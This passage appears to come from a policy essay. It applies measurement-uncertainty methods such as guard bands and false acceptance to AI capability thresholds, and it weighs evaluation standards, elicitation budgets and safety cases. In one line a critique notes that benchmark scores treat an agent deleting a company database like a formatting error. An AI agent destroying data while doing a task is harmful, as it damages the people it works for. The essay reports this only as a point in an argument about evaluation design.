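### Limits, errors and guard bands

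The main guide to these methods is JCGM 106, written by a joint committee of international measurement and standards bodies. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), which works to harmonise countries' measurement rules, republished it as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012).

The guide's method is to calculate the probability that the true value is on the right side of the limit. In one example, a drinks can must withstand at least 490 kilopascals of pressure. A test measures its strength as 509.7 kilopascals. The standard uncertainty, which is the typical size of the error, whatever its cause, is 8.6 kilopascals, so the result is 2.3 standard uncertainties above the limit. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is a 99% probability that the can was strong enough.

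An inspector can pass a product that breaks the limit, which is a false acceptance, or fail one that meets it, which is a false rejection. If a law requires safeguards for AI models that score 50 or more, a false acceptance lets a model go without safeguards although its true value is at least 50, and a false rejection imposes them on a model whose true value is below 50.

The simplest rule is to compare the measured value directly with the limit. Measurement scientists call this simple acceptance, or "shared risk", because the producer and the customer share the consequences of mistakes. A product measured exactly at the limit has about a 50% chance of being on the wrong side of it. The rule is reasonable when measurements are precise. For some measuring instruments, the inspector's expanded uncertainty (twice the standard uncertainty) must be no more than a third of the error that the law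 permits. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from UKAS, the body that accredits British laboratories, explains why simple acceptance criteria are not a valid decision rule on their own.

A guard band is a margin between the legal limit and the measured value at which the inspector acts. With guarded acceptance, a product passes only if it beats the limit by that margin, so fewer bad products pass but more good ones fail. Guarded rejection has the opposite effect, because a product fails only if it misses the limit by the margin. OIML's guide illustrates guarded rejection with speeding tickets. If a radar gun has a standard uncertainty of 2% and the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h, they should issue a ticket only at 107 km/h or more.

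The regulator has to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt, which the guide treats as a policy question. Guarded acceptance suits a rule meant to keep dangerous models from going without safeguards. Guarded rejection would be fairer if the penalty for exceeding the threshold were a large fine.

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory that declares a pass or fail to state its decision rule and document the risk of error. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, the global association of laboratory accreditors, adds that the laboratory and its customer should agree on the rule before the measurement. Otherwise they could choose the guard band to get the result they want, since a measurement that passes with a narrow band may fail with a wider one.

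### A score of 45 against a threshold of 50

In a hypothetical case, a law requires safeguards for any model that scores 50 or more. The law defines a model's true value as the average score that all competent testers would get. One institute tests a model and reports 45.

If testers' scores follow a bell curve around the true value, taken here as the average over testers, their standard deviation might be 4.7 points, the spread between the three institutes that tested Llama 3.1 on reading questions in 2024. A threshold of 50 is then 5/4.7, or 1.06, standard deviations above a reported score of 45, so there is roughly a 14% chance that the true value exceeds the threshold.

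A regulator who accepts a risk of at most 5% needs a guard band of 1.645 × 4.7, or about 7.7 points. Only models that score 42.3 or less are then exempt from the safeguards, so the model at 45 needs them. If three independent testers measure the model, the standard deviation of their average is 4.7/√3, or 2.7 points. The guard band shrinks to about 4.5 points, which raises the cut-off to 45.5, and the same model would be exempt if the testers' average were 45.

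| Highest accepted risk of false acceptance | Guard band with one tester | Cut-off | Guard band with three testers | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (simple acceptance) | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 10% | 6.0 | 44.0 | 3.5 | 46.5 |
| 5% | 7.7 | 42.3 | 4.5 | 45.5 |
| 1% | 10.9 | 39.1 | 6.3 | 43.7 |

This caution means that some models that should pass will fail. With a 5% guard band, a model whose true value is 40 has a 31% chance of failing if one institute tests it, but only a 2% chance if three do. A developer that is confident in its model would therefore benefit from paying for two more tests.

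ILAC also describes a rule with four outcomes, which the regulator could use instead of a simple pass or fail. Here, a model would pass with a score up to 42.3, pass conditionally between 42.3 and 50, fail conditionally between 50 and 57.7, and fail above that. The law could require more testers to evaluate conditional cases, so the model at 45 would get a second and third test before anyone restricted it.

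*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar choice for measurements of uplift. A developer could check whether the average estimate is below the threshold, or whether the upper end of its confidence interval is. The invented model would pass the first check, because its score of 45 is below 50, but fail the second, because its 95% interval extends up to 54.2. The paper also suggests that regulators could ban a model from sensitive uses, such as healthcare, while estimates of its risk are very uncertain.

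### How far to trust the calculation

The 14% figure assumes that the regulator knows nothing about the model except its score, but other evidence might make a high or low value more likely. The threshold could also affect which models the regulator sees, because a developer who wants to avoid safeguards has a reason to aim for a score just below it. According to OIML's guide, inspectors make more mistakes when many products are close to the limit.

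The calculation also treats the 4.7 points as exact, although it is estimated from only three scores. The guide allows for this kind of uncertainty in an example about nandrolone, a banned growth promoter in livestock. The laboratory estimated its measurement error from ten samples, so it used a multiplier of 1.83 instead of 1.645. With three scores, the multiplier is 2.92, which widens the guard band from 7.7 to 13.7 points with one tester and from 4.5 to 7.9 with three. An average of 45 from three testers is then no longer low enough. The chance that the model with one score of 45 is over the line rises from 14% to about 20%.

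Even a precise figure for reading questions might not apply to tests of hacking or other agent tasks. Singapore's and Korea's institutes got results 23 points apart for one model on office tasks. If gaps of that size were typical, the standard deviation between testers would be about 16 points and the 5% guard band about 27. Small tests also add chance error. With 200 tasks, a standard error of 3.5 points would raise the standard deviation from 4.7 to 5.9 points and the guard band to 9.6.

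The most serious problem is that all the testers could be wrong in the same direction. OIML's method is for measurements already corrected for every known systematic error. Suppose instead that every institute uses too small a token budget, and the model would score 6 points higher with a real attacker's budget. That error is plausible, since doubling the budget adds about 5 points in UK AISI's illustration.

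| Testers, with an average score of 45 | Risk that the regulator calculates | Risk after adding the missing 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 64% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 98% |

Adding testers makes the regulator more confident in a score that is too low, because the average settles at 45 when the model can reach 51. A guard band based on disagreement between testers can't correct an error they all share. The regulator would need a separate allowance for weak elicitation, perhaps set by having a well-funded team retest a few models with much larger budgets.

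Anti-doping testing has a practical way to set the part of the margin that covers disagreement between laboratories. According to ILAC, the World Anti-Doping Agency adds a guard band to the legal limit for a substance. The band is 1.645 times the largest standard uncertainty the agency allows, a maximum it usually sets using test rounds in which many laboratories take part. The margin is the same for every laboratory, so an athlete's case doesn't depend on how large an uncertainty the laboratory claims. AI safety institutes could copy this system, but they would need far larger joint exercises than those held so far.

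Some AI researchers already use guard bands. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) applies one in deciding whether to roll out a system that uses sensors underground. By the time of a later measurement, 53 of the 95 categories the system had learned were no longer present. Random guessing would choose one of these 53 about 56% of the time, and the researchers allowed the system to do so at most half as often, 27.9% of the time. They set this margin with a simple rule rather than a study of how far testers disagree.

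### The argument against regulating by score

Guard bands are useful only if the score is worth regulating in the first place. The case against using scores for this can be put as an argument with three premises:

1. A rule needs a number that means the same for every company.
2. Evaluation scores depend on the testers' choices.
3. Fixing those choices makes a score a worse measure of ability.
4. Therefore, scores cannot carry the rule.

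### Rules without a common number

The first premise is too strong. Bank supervisors enforce a minimum capital ratio that doesn't mean quite the same for every bank, and they use the output floor to limit the differences. Lawmakers can also regulate without a common number. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as medical software that looks for skin cancer, to have an "appropriate level of accuracy". Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues explain in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) that this follows the usual pattern of EU product law, which states the result to achieve and leaves technical details to standards.

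The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) takes a similar approach to the most capable models. Each company that signs writes its own framework, which defines tiers of risk, justifies the company's criteria for acceptable risk, and outlines the safeguards needed at each tier. Before releasing a model, the company must carry out a full risk assessment and decide whether the risks are acceptable. The EU's AI Office gets an unredacted copy of the framework, so regulators can check whether the company followed a sound procedure without comparing its scores with anyone else's. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, predicts that the Code will make leading companies' practices safer.

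A regulator could go further and ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. A hacking score of 45 would be one piece of that evidence. The company would also have to show that it had tried hard to elicit the model's ability, and that its safeguards would work even if the score understated that ability. The regulator would judge the argument as a whole.

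Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standards on accuracy to concentrate on procedure and leave the hard choices to companies, and ultimately to the agencies that enforce the law. They warn that companies could then comply by running superficial tests, which outsiders would struggle to challenge because auditors and regulators often have limited access and resources. Two companies could also follow the same procedure and accept very different risks. A procedural rule avoids the need for a common number, but an official still has to decide whether a particular company's evidence is good enough. Any rule that takes effect automatically at a certain score still requires a common number.

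### Common standards and a body to keep them

Testers' choices affect measurements in every field, so the second premise matters only if regulators can't control those choices. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) think regulators can. Their working paper, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, proposes an EU taskforce of independent experts to set standards for testing general-purpose AI (GPAI). The taskforce would update the standards regularly, for instance once a year, approve outside evaluators, and audit tests run by developers, those evaluators and the AI Office.

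The taskforce would sit inside either the Scientific Panel or the Advisory Forum, both of which the AI Act provides for. On the panel, its members would have to be independent of AI companies. The forum would allow industry experts to join.

The proposal has four criteria for a good evaluation. Three are internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, all of which the Code of Practice now requires. The fourth is portability, meaning that different organisations can easily run the same test on their own systems. The test software should be almost "plug and play", work with any model or scaffold, and let testers exchange the improvements they add to a model, such as better tools.

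Portability would help testers find out why their scores differ. If the British institute reported 45 and the Korean one 53, each could rerun the test with the other's scaffold and see whether the 8-point gap disappeared. But portable software doesn't guarantee equal scores, because two institutes could run the same package with different token budgets. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), a later collection of good practices, lists the other three criteria among its aims, but not portability.

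Paskov and colleagues also want developers to disclose how many employee-hours they spent on an evaluation. A regulator could then at least see that one company had spent two days on a test and another two months. The taskforce could check whether a developer's score was too low, because it would have access to models without their safeguards and could fine-tune them.

A critic could reply that AI differs from other fields in a more basic way, because a model's success rate depends on the prompt, scaffold and budget. OIML's guide applies to quantities with "an essentially unique true value", like the amount of nandrolone in a blood sample, which is the same whichever laboratory tests it. Lawmakers can get around this by making the test procedure part of the legal definition. For example, they could define the quantity as the share of 200 named tasks that a model solves in a specified scaffold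 with 50 million tokens per attempt. Every institute should then get the same result, apart from chance and technical faults.

### Fixed protocols and better attackers

The third premise is an objection to this solution. A protocol written into law would suit some models better than others, for the same reason that uniform settings do, and attackers wouldn't have to follow it. The Code of Practice instead requires elicitation that matches that of potential misusers, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises. This requirement leaves open the choices that a fixed protocol would settle in advance.

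Paskov and colleagues agree that rigid standards could do harm, so they want a permanent body that keeps revising them. Everyone could use the same protocol this year and a stronger one next year.

However, each revision would change what the threshold means. Suppose a better scaffold adds 8 points to every model's score. A model that scored 45 under the old protocol now scores 53, so a law that keeps its threshold at 50 becomes stricter without a vote. The taskforce could recommend raising the threshold to 58. But if the scaffold adds 2 points to one model and 15 to another, no single adjustment will keep the rule equally strict for both. The taskforce's proposers also worry that bureaucracy and low public-sector salaries could slow it down, that extra paperwork could deter new evaluators, and that official standards could create a false sense of security.

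A regulator could also fix only a minimum protocol and let testers try harder. A model would need safeguards as soon as any competent tester got it to 50 without cheating. This would keep the test close to what attackers can do, because a success is good evidence of ability however much effort it took. But the result would depend on how many testers tried. With a standard deviation of 4.7 points, the highest of three scores is on average about 4 points above the true value, and the highest of ten about 7 points. A famous model would attract more testers than an obscure one and could face stricter rules for the same ability.

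The third premise therefore holds up better than the other two. A fixed protocol measures performance under one set of conditions, and its score is a poorer measure of the danger the more those conditions differ from an attacker's.

### Scores as one part of a rule

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would rule out only laws that depend on a score alone. In the nandrolone example, a high reading makes the sample suspect and leads to a confirmatory test, rather than proving an offence. Similarly, under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, companies run quick evaluations at chosen points during a model's development, and the results can lead to a deeper assessment. These quick tests don't have to meet the Code's full requirements for evaluations. A false alarm takes up some staff time instead of delaying a release. A false acceptance is still a problem, because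 a model that scores lower than it should may escape the deeper assessment.

Some researchers doubt that a benchmark score should have even this much influence if it counts only correct answers. The Princeton group's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* points out that such a score counts a badly formatted reply and a deleted company database as equal failures. Aircraft systems must meet reliability targets that depend on how serious a failure would be, and the group wants similar thresholds to inform decisions about deploying AI. An agent would have to behave consistently and keep its failures rare and mild, as well as have a high success rate.

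Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues object more generally that deciding what score is good enough is a moral judgement. They describe an app that claims to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that an app that never reported it could score about as well on the general population. Setting a threshold for such an app means deciding how many healthy people it is acceptable to alarm in order to catch one more cancer. Hacking tests require the same kind of judgement. A model that solves 30% of the tasks, including several attacks on power-grid software, may be more dangerous than one that solves 60% but none of those attacks. Even if testers agreed perfectly, lawmakers would still have to decide whether to put the line at 50, at 30 or on a different test.

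Regulators could instead focus on the harm that AI systems cause and leave testing methods to companies. Paskov and colleagues mention this outcome-based approach as a possible complement to, or substitute for, their taskforce. It would avoid the problem of comparing scores, and it could work for frequent, limited harms such as wrong refunds. It would work poorly for a rare, catastrophic attack, because the regulator would have no outcome to act on until after the attack.
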